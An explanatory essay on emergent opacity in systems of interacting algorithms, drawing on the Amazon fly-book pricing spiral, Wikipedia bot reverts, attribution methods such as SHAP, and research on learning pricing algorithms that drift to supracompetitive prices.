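# Emergent opacity in systems of interacting algorithms and AI agents

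## What it means to understand the parts but not the whole

A system of interacting algorithms has emergent opacity when people understand each algorithm but still cannot predict, explain or assign responsibility for what the algorithms do together. Such systems include online shops whose software sets prices based on competitors' prices, exchanges where trading programs respond to each other's orders, and teams of AI agents (programs built on a language model that plan and act with little supervision).

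### Two rules and a book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy Peter Lawrence's out-of-print book *The Making of a Fly* on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies started at $1,730,045.91. Eisen worked out the reason by checking the page daily (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

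One full round therefore multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. A starting price *p* becomes *p* × 1.268ⁿ after *n* rounds, so a $100 book reaches $23.7 million in about 52 rounds, or seven and a half weeks at one round a day. On the first day Eisen recorded, bordeebook's price was 1.270589 times $1,730,045.91, or about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds give a price within $35 of the actual peak of $23,698,655.93, a difference that rounding in the two multipliers can explain. CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) dates Eisen's observations from 8 to 18 April, which matches ten rounds at one a day.

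On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and then bordeebook's fell to $134.97. The prices then started rising again. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the book priced at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN found it at $976.98 two days later.

Neither seller's pricing rule is enough on its own to predict runaway prices. Against a rival whose price stays fixed, profnath's rule settles 0.17% below that price and bordeebook's settles 27% above it. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the price would have halved in a little over 200 rounds. Prices explode if the product of the two rules' multipliers is above 1 and dwindle if it is below 1, and that product can't be calculated from either seller's software alone. Someone who knew both rules could predict the outcome with school algebra.

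Each rule also made reasonable sense for a shop. Eisen supposed that profnath owned a copy and wanted to slightly undercut other sellers, while bordeebook owned none, relied on its better customer ratings, and needed a margin to buy the book elsewhere if an order came in. These motives are guesswork, and neither the sellers nor Amazon replied when CNN asked for comment.

### The vocabulary

A *component* is one algorithm, model or agent in a larger system. Its *rule*, such as "multiply the other price by 0.9983", determines how it turns inputs into actions. The *state* of a system is the set of current quantities a person needs to work out what comes next. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a control engineering textbook, gives the example of the planets, whose present positions and velocities are enough to predict their motion without knowing their past positions. For the booksellers,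 the state is the two current prices and whose turn it is.

A *coupling* is any channel by which one component's output changes another's input. On Amazon the channel was the public listing; elsewhere it may be a market price, a message, or data from which several models learn. A *feedback loop* is a chain of couplings through which a component's output later affects its own input. Åström and Murray point out that ordinary cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular here because each system influences the other, so the analyst has to consider the loop as a whole.

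Feedback can be useful, and engineers have used it deliberately since the steam engine's centrifugal governor. When the engine speeds up, a pair of weighted balls spreads apart and pulls a linkage that closes the throttle. The governor's loop shrinks a disturbance, while the booksellers' loop enlarged one by 27% a day.

The same textbook shows a less obvious problem with describing the parts first and connecting them later. A capacitor has one state variable, its voltage. If an engineer joins two capacitors in parallel, their voltages have to be equal, and one of the two variables disappears. The right description of a part thus depends on what it is connected to. Something similar happens on Amazon. Just after bordeebook reprices, profnath's price equals bordeebook's divided by 1.270589, so either price is enough to calculate the other.

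### Prediction, explanation and attribution

A person who faces a system like this may lack any of three things. *Prediction* is knowing what the system will do next, or would do after some change. *Explanation* is knowing how the components and couplings produce its behaviour. *Attribution* is knowing which component or step was responsible for an outcome. The word "understanding" usually covers all three, but a person can have some of these without the others, even in the case of the fly book.

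Someone who recorded only the higher price would have seen it grow by 26.8% a round, and could have forecast the next figure almost to the dollar without knowing why it was rising or suspecting that a second seller was involved. Knowing both sellers' rules would have fully explained the climb, but not when a person would step in, as happened on 19 April. The rules did not predict the later prices either. Starting from $106.23, they take the higher price from $217 to $275 in one round, and later from $904 to $1,147, so they never produce the $237.19 or the $976.98 that people saw. Perhaps a seller had changed a multiplier or repriced by hand.

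With the sellers' formula, an analyst can calculate the price after any number of rounds without working through each one. Some systems have no such formula, so an analyst can derive their behaviour only by simulating the components. Philosophers call this weak emergence.

It is harder to say which seller was responsible for the fly book's $23.7 million price. Bordeebook's multiplier was the one above 1, but without profnath's daily repricing, bordeebook's price would have stayed 27% above profnath's. The spiral required both sellers' rules, so both are responsible under a but-for test. Asking who could have prevented the spiral does not single out one seller either. Victor Rosenman, whose company Feedvisor sells repricing software, told CNN that a price ceiling would have stopped it, and either seller could have set one.

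An engineer might switch off components one at a time until the trouble stops. In many systems this is a good way to find the faulty component before anyone knows the mechanism. But with the two booksellers, switching off either one would stop the trouble, so the engineer would blame whichever one they switched off first.

More formal methods run into the same difficulty. SHAP, a widely used technique, divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs by averaging what each input adds across all possible subsets of inputs. Applied to the booksellers, it would give each almost exactly half the credit, because nearly all of the $23.7 million appears only when both rules are running. We learn nothing about the sellers from this even split, because it comes from the averaging.

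*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to using SHAP on systems of AI agents. In a pipeline where one module perceives, another plans and a third operates tools, most subsets of the modules cannot do the task. A planner without the perception module that feeds it has no meaningful score, so SHAP cannot average scores across subsets.

Zhu and colleagues also describe how delay can hide which step caused a failure. An error of perception at one step may narrow the system's reasoning two steps later, affect its choice of tool two steps after that, and appear as a failed action at the seventh step. A *component-level explanation*, which describes each component separately, can accurately explain why the agent chose that seventh action and still miss the earlier error that made it fail. This is a scenario, so it doesn't show how often real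 failures happen this way. The point about SHAP doesn't depend on measurement, because it concerns what the method requires before anyone can compute it.

### Opacity inside a model and between models

Much of the writing on opaque algorithms concerns the difficulty of understanding a single system. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) calls a system opaque if some barrier hinders knowledge or understanding of it, and lists eight sources of opacity. Some come from the system's structure, as when a neural network (a model made of many simple numerical units whose settings come from training) represents information in patterns that match no human concept. Others come from the analyst, who may lack the skill, tools or computing time. The rest are social. Companies keep code secret, specialists cannot check one another's work, and the last programmers fluent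 in COBOL, a 1950s language still used in business software, are retiring.

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, warns that interacting AI agents could become "two-layered black boxes", with one opaque layer inside each agent and another arising from their interactions. He worries mainly about attribution. After some harm, an investigator would have to find out which agent started it and how it spread, but statistical methods for inferring causes from data are weakest when the units under study influence each other and effects feed back into their causes.

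The second layer of opacity does not depend on the first, so understanding every agent would not complete most of the work of understanding the system. The second layer can exist even when every component is a few lines of readable code, as with the booksellers, who needed only one line each.

Wikipedia is a larger example. Its bots are scripts that volunteers write for chores such as checking spelling or adding links, and the site approves each one. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted the reverts among all edits to 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. A revert undoes another editor's change by restoring an earlier version. Over the decade, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, compared with an average of 3 for humans. Bots edit far more than people do, though, and a smaller share of their edits were reverts.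 Some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years, typically with about a month between reverts.

Tsvetkova and colleagues traced most of this conflict to bots that maintained links between language editions. Naming conventions differed slightly between editions, and the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. The researchers think the conflict ended after 2013, when many editions moved those links to a shared database.

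Other researchers dispute that there was much of a conflict. Geiger and Halfaker, in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the study, examined the supposed fights in context as well as counting them, and claim to refute some of its conclusions. GroupLens' *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* gives a reason for doubt: a number of routine jobs require bots to revert each other's edits. This criticism makes the figure of 105 a much weaker measure of conflict. The scripts were simple and the edits were on record, yet competent people still disagreed about whether the system was malfunctioning or working as intended. Reading any one script more closely would not have settled the matter, because whether a revert is conflict or routine maintenance depends on what the other bot was there to do.

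A neural network is itself made of many simple interacting units, so it is fair to object that the two layers may be one phenomenon at two scales. Mann and colleagues count interaction among a system's elements as a source of opacity, and remark that what counts as an element depends on the context. This is correct, but in practice the boundary between components is rarely arbitrary, because it tends to follow ownership. One firm writes a component, tests it and can inspect it. Nobody designed or tested the combination of profnath and bordeebook. From the beginning, each seller had half the knowledge that would have made their joint behaviour obvious.

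### Games, equilibria and learning

Neither bookseller's rule included an estimate of profit. Many other algorithms are designed to achieve a goal, and researchers usually analyse several of these together as a *game*, in which each participant's payoff depends on the actions they all choose.

Suppose two sellers have bought identical books for $30 each and can charge either $45 or $50. Ten buyers go to whichever seller is cheaper and split evenly if the prices match. If both charge $50, each sells five books and earns a profit of $100. If one drops to $45, that seller gets all ten buyers and earns $150 while the other earns nothing. If both charge $45, each earns $75.

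A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. If both sellers charge $45, they are in equilibrium, since a seller who alone raised its price to $50 would lose every customer. Both would be better off charging $50, but either could then gain by undercutting the other, so an equilibrium need not be good for the participants. An equilibrium also isn't a forecast, because participants may never reach it. The real booksellers, at $23.7 million, were far from equilibrium, since either could have done better by cutting its price to something a biologist might pay.

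A *learning algorithm* is a rule that changes with experience. Profnath's rule did not learn, since its multiplier stayed at 0.9983 throughout the climb. A seller that learned would keep a running estimate of the profit from each price it had charged and shift towards the better prices, so its state would include those estimates as well as today's price. It would also need a way to learn about prices it had never charged. *Exploration* is the deliberate choice of an action that does not currently look best, to learn about its results. A simple scheme is to charge the price with the highest estimate 95 times in 100 and a random price the other five.

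A seller alone in its market gives up a little profit when it explores, and gets reliable information in return. When two sellers are learning, the information is less reliable because each one's experiments change the sales the other learns from. In the example above, a seller that tries $50 on a day when its rival also happens to try $50 will record a profit of $100, but on most days the rival charges $45 and the same price would earn nothing.

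## When an account of each component explains the system, and when it does not

A description of one seller's pricing rule is not enough to determine that seller's profit when a rival is also choosing prices. In other systems, separate descriptions of the parts are enough to describe the whole.

### Two bits

Two fair coin tosses set two bits, A and B, each to 0 or 1. A device outputs A XOR B, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Learning A alone gives no information about the output, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 because B is as likely to match A as to differ from it. The same is true of learning B alone, but the two bits together determine the output.

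Yet flipping A always flips the output. When B is 0 the output equals A, and when B is 1 it is the opposite of A, so any description of A's effect on the output has to include B.

A different device outputs A + B, which is 0, 1 or 2. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises this output by 1 whatever B is, so an engineer could measure the effects of A and B separately, then add the results. The general condition is *superposition*, which Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, write as f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), meaning that the response to two inputs together equals the sum of the responses to each. The adder satisfies this condition, but XOR doesn't, because each bit alone produces a 1 and the two together produce a 0.

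An analyst cannot distinguish these devices by dividing credit for the output among the inputs, as SHAP does. Suppose the analyst scores each set of bits by how much of the output's variance it accounts for.

| Bits the analyst knows | XOR device | Adder |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| A only | 0% | 50% |
| B only | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| Credit to each bit | 50% | 50% |

In the XOR device, A adds nothing if the analyst learns it first and 100% if the analyst learns it second, which averages to 50%. In the adder, A adds 50% in either order.

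Whether separate accounts add up can also depend on the units. The booksellers' multipliers combine by multiplication, so their logarithms add. Profnath's is −0.0017 and bordeebook's is 0.2395, and the sum, 0.2378, corresponds to growth of 26.8% a round. On this scale, bordeebook supplied all the growth and profnath slowed it very slightly, which is more informative than splitting the $23.7 million equally between them. But the sum describes the market only because each seller was following the other's price. If bordeebook had followed a third shop with a fixed price, adding the two logarithms would not have predicted how prices changed.

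The philosophers of science William Bechtel and Robert Richardson defend explanation by parts by pointing out that it includes how the parts are organised. A list of bicycle parts does not explain a bicycle, but the list and the assembly instructions together might. Their defence works for XOR, since nothing is left to explain once a person knows how the device combines its bits. Only the narrower component-level explanation, which leaves out organisation, fails. The defence is less help with profnath, who had half the components and did not know how they were organised. Even a person who knows all the components and their organisation may be unable to work out what the assembled system will do.

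### Weak couplings and strong ones

In some systems, a person can ignore most of the organisation. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) showed when this is possible, using the example of a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After several hours, those within a room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

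If the cubicles are of equal size, the temperature Tᵢ of each one changes at the rate

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ),

where rᵢⱼ measures how easily heat passes between cubicles *i* and *j*. Write all the coefficients rᵢⱼ in a square grid, with cubicles of the same room next to each other. The large numbers then fall in blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is no bigger than some small ε. Simon calls a system with such a grid *nearly decomposable*. In the short run, each block behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, a block depends on the others only through aggregates. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

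The smallest case has four cubicles in a row, two to a room, with a coefficient of 1 across each partition and 0.01 across the wall between the rooms. Solving the equations shows that temperature differences within a room fade about 200 times faster than the difference between the rooms. If the cubicles start at 10, 20, 20 and 30 degrees, the rooms first settle near 15 and 25, then both drift slowly towards 20. Swapping the starting temperatures within each room, to give 20, 10, 30 and 20, makes almost no difference, because each room settles before much heat has crossed the wall.

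If the wall is as thin as the partitions, differences within a room fade only 3.4 times faster than the difference between rooms, and the order of the cubicles starts to matter. In the first arrangement, both cubicles next to the wall are at 20 degrees, so at first no heat crosses it. After the swap, a cubicle at 10 degrees adjoins one at 30, and heat crosses quickly. The room averages are 15 and 25 in both arrangements, so an observer with one thermometer per room could not predict whether heat would cross the wall at first. Studying one room alone no longer works either, even for a short time.

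Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, but he thought them common in nature. He explained this with two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. One builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever a phone call interrupts him. If the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added, the second watchmaker takes thousands of times longer per watch. Systems made of stable blocks therefore tend to appear first. Human groups have a further reason to be nearly decomposable, because a person can hold only one conversation at a time, which limits how many strong couplings anyone can have.

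These reasons are weak grounds for expecting near-decomposability among algorithms from different owners. Each firm may build its own software in modules, but nobody designed the market in which the programs interact that way, and a program can respond to many rivals at once. The pricing of the fly book was about as far from near-decomposable as a system can get. Each seller's next price depended only on the other's price, not on its own previous price, so in the grid for this system the diagonal entries are zero and all the nonzero entries are off the diagonal.

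Couplings can also change. *Simon on complexity* (2013) argues that Simon's view of social complexity is significantly incomplete because he never absorbed the theory of complex adaptive systems, whose members adjust to one another. If sellers start responding to rivals they used to ignore, an analyst may no longer be able to study the market in separate blocks.

Simon suspected that people might be largely unable to understand complex systems without this structure, because working out all the interactions would exceed anyone's memory or computing power. Strong coupling alone does not make a system that hard to understand. The two booksellers were completely coupled, yet calculating the outcome takes only one multiplication per round. The difficulty arises when many components are strongly coupled, or when the components respond in ways that no simple formula summarises.

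### Behaviour that people can derive only by simulation

Physicists met this difficulty in matter whose basic laws they already knew. In *More Is Different*, Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the universe from them. He compared molecules that obey the same quantum laws but whose useful description changes with size. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that turns inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Physicists don't expect a sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, to invert at all, so they can treat its handedness as fixed.

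Anderson's most striking example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials. Physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain it 30 years before they did so. The delay is good evidence that most of the work of explaining a system can remain after its rules are known. It does not show that such an explanation is impossible, since physicists eventually found one.

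Weak emergence is a stricter idea. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines it for systems whose small parts change according to a rule. A large-scale feature made up of the states of those parts is weakly emergent if a person can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step after step.

His main example is the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid where each cell is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if it had fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. Some patterns never change, and others grow forever. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, spreads irregularly and produces smaller patterns that move away across the grid.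 As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it. After 1,103 steps it settles into a stable state that fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

Running the pattern answers the question without explaining much. Bedau admits that such derivations are "awash with accidental information" and can hide a simpler account of the same behaviour, such as a law about averages. Predicting the behaviour is therefore easier here than explaining it, although the prediction takes as many steps as the behaviour itself.

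The philosopher Paul Humphreys uses the term *epistemic opacity* for a related problem. As Stein and Raidl present it, a computer simulation is epistemically opaque when people, because their reasoning is finite, cannot know every relevant step that leads to its result. They add that "relevant step" is often vague, and may cover only the computation or also the modeller's choices. On either reading, whether a simulation is opaque depends on the person. A mind with a far larger memory could survey all 1,103 steps of the R pentomino's run at once, so the run would not be opaque to it. But if the R pentomino is weakly emergent, this mind would still have to go through the steps.

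Emergent opacity requires neither of these. The rise in the fly book's price was not weakly emergent, since it follows a formula. It was opaque to the sellers because neither knew both pricing rules. Bedau's definition of weak emergence leaves out this problem because it assumes complete knowledge of the rule and the starting state, which participants in a real market rarely have.

### Whether emergence is only ignorance

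A sceptic can reply that "emergent" is just a label for what current theory cannot handle. Superconductivity, for example, would have looked underivable before physicists explained it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports two versions of this objection. Epstein described the view as an attempt to preserve a "mystery gap" between the large scale and the small, and Wilson objected that weak emergence can only be a fact about knowledge.

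Bedau answers that his definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. Similarly, whether a large number is prime does not depend on whether anyone has managed to factor it. A calculator of unlimited speed would finish the simulation sooner than a person, but it would still have to run it. Bedau returned to the objection in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), which locates the complexity in the web of small-scale causes itself.

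This answers the sceptic about what the term means, but not about which systems it applies to. Bedau knows of no proof that the R pentomino has to be simulated. His evidence is empirical, and here it is largely that no one knows of a shortcut, which the sceptic can fairly call ignorance. Proofs that the Game of Life has no general shortcut do not settle whether this one pattern has one. Calling a market of pricing algorithms weakly emergent is therefore a conjecture, which could be refuted by finding a formula that predicts the market without simulation. The conjecture may still be reasonable if good mathematicians have looked hard for such a formula.

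Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats weak emergence as unpredictability, whereas Bedau's weakly emergent features can in principle be predicted by simulation. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* notes that philosophers disagree about what counts as an explanation, and so about when one theory explains another. The R pentomino has an explanation if a faithful simulation counts as one, but not yet if a person must be able to follow the explanation, and no further fact about the pattern would settle which standard to use.

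The label "weakly emergent" is also very broad. Bedau allows that a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent from its molecules, even though it is easy to predict what a knife will do. Two questions matter more to someone responsible for a system of algorithms. One is whether a calculation shorter than the simulation can predict the system's behavior, which is a mathematical question. The other is whether anyone can obtain all the rules, which usually depends on the firms that hold them.

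### From one neural network to many models

Stein and Raidl ask why even people with full access to the training of a neural network often fail to understand how it learns. Their subject is a single network learning from labelled examples. Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. At each step a program calculates the *gradient*, a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how the error would change if that weight changed. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

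new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope for that weight.

Each slope generally depends on the current values of all the weights, so a change in one weight can alter the next adjustment to every other. Stein and Raidl suggest that this feedback loop may be one reason researchers lack a usable formula for the course of training in realistic networks. Without such a formula, researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual hazards of statistics, including results that others can't reproduce.

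The suggestion is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with natural systems rather than a test that removes the feedback. Feedback alone is also not enough to make a system opaque. Fitting a straight line by the same method involves the same loop, yet a formula gives the weights at every step. Realistic networks differ because their units respond nonlinearly, so superposition fails.

Their other two features are sensitivity to the starting weights and to the training data. They cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which a network learned its task under one scheme for drawing the starting weights but failed under another that differed in a single parameter. They also cite one by Koh and Liang in which an imperceptible change to one training image flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images. These cases show that a person with full access to a system may still lack even a rough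 idea of what a change will do, so publishing every seller's code would not by itself make a market of learning sellers understandable.

Much of the rest changes when there are many models. Training adjusts all the weights of one network to reduce a single measure of error, but rival firms use their models to pursue separate profits, and there may be no one quantity that the models jointly reduce. Stein and Raidl treat the training data as external to the network. When models are coupled, part of each one's data comes from the others' behaviour, so the data are part of the feedback loop too.

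Systems of interacting algorithms are also harder to access. A researcher who wants to know how a network learns can rerun the real training process. Stein and Raidl therefore hold that the study of networks avoids a difficulty of the natural sciences, where researchers often have to study a simulation instead of the real system. But nobody can rerun Amazon as it was in April 2011. An outsider would have to build a model of the sellers, without being sure it was the right one.

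The links between firms' models are often easier to change than the feedback within a single model, though. Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity in machine learning may be irreducible, because removing the feedback would change how networks learn. A marketplace could often loosen the coupling between firms without changing any firm's software. If Amazon had let each bookseller reprice only once a month, the same two rules would have taken more than four years to raise the price of a $100 book to $23.7 million.

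## Pricing algorithms that learn from each other's effects

The Amazon booksellers each followed the other's listed price. Sellers whose software learns from sales can affect each other even without looking at each other's prices, because a price cut by one takes customers from the other. Economists want to know whether this interaction can produce *supracompetitive prices*, meaning prices above those that independent competing sellers would reach in Nash equilibrium.

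### A seller that ignores its rival

One simple kind of pricing software estimates a demand curve by fitting a straight line to the seller's own past prices and sales. It then charges the price that would earn the most if the line were right, adds the resulting sales to its data, and fits the line again. When two sellers use this software, each new price also changes the other seller's sales, and therefore the data used to fit the other's next line.

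Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, call a seller "oblivious" if its demand curve leaves out competitors' prices. In one of their example markets, two sellers try to maximise revenue, and each sells on average

sales = 2.5 − own price + 0.4 × rival's price.

A seller that raises its price by 0.10 loses 0.10 units of sales, and gains back 0.04 if its rival does the same. In Nash equilibrium, each seller charges 1.5625 and earns about 2.44 per period. If they set prices jointly, as a cartel would, each would charge 2.083 and earn about 2.60.

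The slope that an oblivious seller fits depends on how its rival's price moved. Suppose both sellers charged 1.50 on some days and 1.70 on others, always together. Each sold 1.60 units at the lower price and 1.48 at the higher one. In each seller's records, sales fell by only 0.12 units when its price rose by 0.20, but they would have fallen by 0.20 units if it had raised its price alone. The line through these points is 2.5 − 0.6 × price, and the best price on it is 2.083. This is the cartel price, because the seller has unintentionally measured how its sales change when both prices rise together.

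Statisticians call this *omitted-variable bias*, which occurs when a model leaves out something that affects the outcome and attributes that effect to something else that varies with it.

The same market can illustrate the cases between lockstep and independence. Assume that the two sellers' past prices have the same average *p*, the same variance and a correlation of *r*. The fitted slope is then −1 + 0.4*r*. Average sales are 2.5 − 0.6*p*, and the line has to pass through that point, so its intercept is 2.5 + 0.4(1 − *r*)*p*. The best price on a line is its intercept divided by twice its steepness. If that price equals *p*, the sellers have no reason to move, and solving for *p* gives

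*p* = 2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4*r*).

| Correlation of the two prices | Fitted slope | Self-consistent price |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.2 | 1.39 |
| 0 | −1.0 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.79 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.08 |

The correlation is a property of the two sellers together, so it appears in neither seller's code. Neither seller could calculate it from its own records, which contain no rival prices. An auditor who read both programs would find two identical, fairly ordinary attempts to estimate demand.

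At the cartel price, either seller could earn 6.7% more by cutting its price to 1.67 while the other kept its price unchanged. But the seller's fitted line does not show this gain. The seller could discover it only by changing its price at times when its rival's price stayed the same.

### Three runs of one market

Pricing software can create such changes by experimenting. Wu and Zeevi's sellers add a small random amount to each price and shrink these amounts over time, on a schedule that works well for a seller with no competitors. In a 10,000-period simulation of the market above, the typical size of the random amount fell from about 0.13 to about 0.016.

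Wu and Zeevi show three runs of this simulation with the same demand, software and schedule. Prices ended near the competitive level in one run, near the cartel level in another, and close to neither in the third.

They prove that when experiments shrink in roughly this way, each seller's average price settles, but at a level that can differ from run to run. With two sellers, the long-run conditions are two equations in four unknowns: the two average prices and two numbers describing how the prices moved together. Someone who knew the demand curve and both programs completely could therefore narrow the range of possible prices but not determine the price, unless they also had every random draw and could simulate the run.

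After a run ends, an analyst with both sellers' records can calculate how their prices moved together and fully explain the final price, but the analyst could not have predicted before the run whether customers would pay 1.56 or 2.08.

### When ignoring rivals raises prices

The lockstep example assumed that the sellers' prices were correlated. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that the correlation can also arise without anyone arranging it. The paper's sellers experiment only at the start, when each charges random prices around its own average, independently of the others. After that, each always charges the price that is best according to its fitted line.

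Suppose the two sellers in Wu and Zeevi's market start with random prices averaging 1.40. These prices are unrelated, so with enough data both sellers fit the correct slope of −1, and both move to 1.53. In both sets of records, this shared rise of 0.13 appears to reduce sales by 0.078 units instead of 0.13. The next lines the sellers fit are therefore flatter, and both raise their prices again. Baek and colleagues prove that once every seller's price is above its own past average, no seller can be the first to fall back below, so the prices stay correlated.

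They find that prices end up above the Nash level if the sellers start at similar prices, either all above or all below it. The further the starting prices are from the Nash level, the more they can differ. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average starting prices meet this condition, whatever the details of demand.

Their most precise result applies to sellers with the same starting average price, in the limit of tiny experiments and a very long run. Sellers who start between the competitive and cartel prices stay where they started, and those who start anywhere else end at the cartel price. In the market above, a starting average of 1.70 would lead to a final price of 1.70, but a lower starting average of 1.40 would lead to a higher final price of 2.083.

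When sellers start near the competitive (Nash) price, chance determines whether prices stay there or rise. Baek and colleagues simulated a market with a competitive price of 0.667 and a monopoly price of 1, and started both sellers at an average price of 0.66. The price stayed near the competitive level in about a quarter of 2,500 runs and rose close to the monopoly level in the rest, so the average over all runs would match hardly any of them.

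The researchers also simulated 801 rental homes in Boston, treating each as a separate firm and basing demand on US census survey data and earlier research. For most starting prices, at least nine in ten rents ended above the competitive benchmark; the exceptions were starting prices near that benchmark. The researchers used actual rents as the benchmark and assumed they were competitive, so the simulation tests the mechanism in a more realistic market but provides no evidence about what Boston landlords do.

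Wu and Zeevi apparently reach the opposite conclusion, that ignoring rivals does not robustly lead to collusive prices. The main difference is that their sellers keep experimenting. Each seller experiments independently of its rival, which weakens the correlation between their prices. If the experiments never shrink, prices converge to the competitive level. The proof requires the experiments to be strong compared with the bias, but the result seems to hold more widely. They simulated 18 markets that violated this requirement by a factor of ten or more, and prices converged in all of them.

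If the experiments do shrink, the outcome depends on how quickly each seller's experiments shrink relative to the other's. When both sellers followed the same schedule, most simulated runs ended above the competitive price. When one seller's experiments shrank much more slowly than the other's, outcomes clustered around the competitive price and the near-collusive ones disappeared. Wu and Zeevi think matching schedules are unlikely in practice unless sellers coordinate.

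Wu and Zeevi also let the sellers choose their methods. A seller that experiments more than its rival learns more accurately, so each has a reason to experiment more than the other, until neither reduces its experiments over time. In the example market, random price changes with a variance of 0.05 would reduce revenue by about 2% indefinitely. A seller that includes its rival's price in its demand curve doesn't need permanent experiments and earns more. Wu and Zeevi therefore expect sellers to stop ignoring each other's prices, after which prices become competitive.

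The two papers agree on most of the mathematics. Baek and colleagues also find that noisier experiments bring prices closer to the Nash level, and they cite other models in which continuing independent experiments lead to that level. The papers differ on the empirical question of whether firms keep experimenting after they start to trust their software. Baek and colleagues' experimental phase can represent the years of manual pricing data that a firm feeds into a new program, which seems to describe many small sellers. Wu and Zeevi's argument about incentives depends on firms finding out that other software would earn more, and a firm that has never tracked its rivals may not find out quickly.

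Wu and Zeevi suggest calling high prices among oblivious sellers "failures to learn" rather than collusion. Customers pay the same price in both cases, but the distinction could matter in court because antitrust law generally requires an agreement.

### Punishment or out-of-date estimates

Much of the recent research on high prices among learning algorithms follows Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their simulated sellers used *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each available action. After an action, the algorithm updates its estimate:

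new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (profit + discounted value of the best next action − old estimate).

The algorithms consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. Calvano and colleagues explain this by reward and punishment. If one seller undercuts, its rival also cuts its price for a limited time, then gradually raises it again. A seller that loses more from the punishment than it gains from undercutting has a reason to keep its price high. The result held when costs, demand and the number of sellers changed. Baek and colleagues respond that it still depends on carefully chosen settings for what the algorithm remembers, how it discounts the future and how often it experiments.

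Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found high prices among simpler Q-learning algorithms. These algorithms keep one estimate per action and no record of what the rival did, so they cannot punish it. The earlier example of two booksellers who can charge $45 or $50 shows how high prices can arise without punishment.

While both sellers charge $50, each earns $100 and its estimate for $50 stays near $100. When one occasionally tries $45, it earns $150, so its estimate for $45 rises until one seller switches to that price. The other soon follows, before many days without sales have lowered its estimate for $50. Both then earn $75, and their estimates for $45 fall. Neither tries $50 often, so both still have an out-of-date estimate for it close to $100. Once their estimates for $45 fall below this, the two sellers return to $50 at nearly the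 same time, and the $100 they then earn appears to confirm the old estimate.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The sellers experiment independently, but their estimates become correlated because each one's profit depends on both prices. Whether the cycle develops depends on how fast the algorithm updates its estimates for prices it rarely charges. It disappears if the algorithm updates every estimate at the same speed. A marketplace could also prevent the cycle by giving the algorithms enough feedback, for example by reporting what each seller would have earned at the other price.

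High prices could therefore come from punishment, coupled estimates or demand curves with omitted-variable bias. An experimenter could learn more about the cause by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single period. A rival that punishes would cut its own price in response and then raise it again. A rival of the kind Banchio and Mantegazza studied would record only one period of poor profit, and a seller oblivious to its rivals would add one point to its demand data.

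The remedies also differ by explanation. Better feedback removes coupled estimates, and independent experiments weaken omitted-variable bias, but neither gives a seller that expects punishment a reason to cut its price. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that their result shows a gap in competition policy, because a regulator looking for reward and punishment would not find any.

### German petrol stations

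Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because outsiders rarely have access to the pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). In local markets with two competing firms, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

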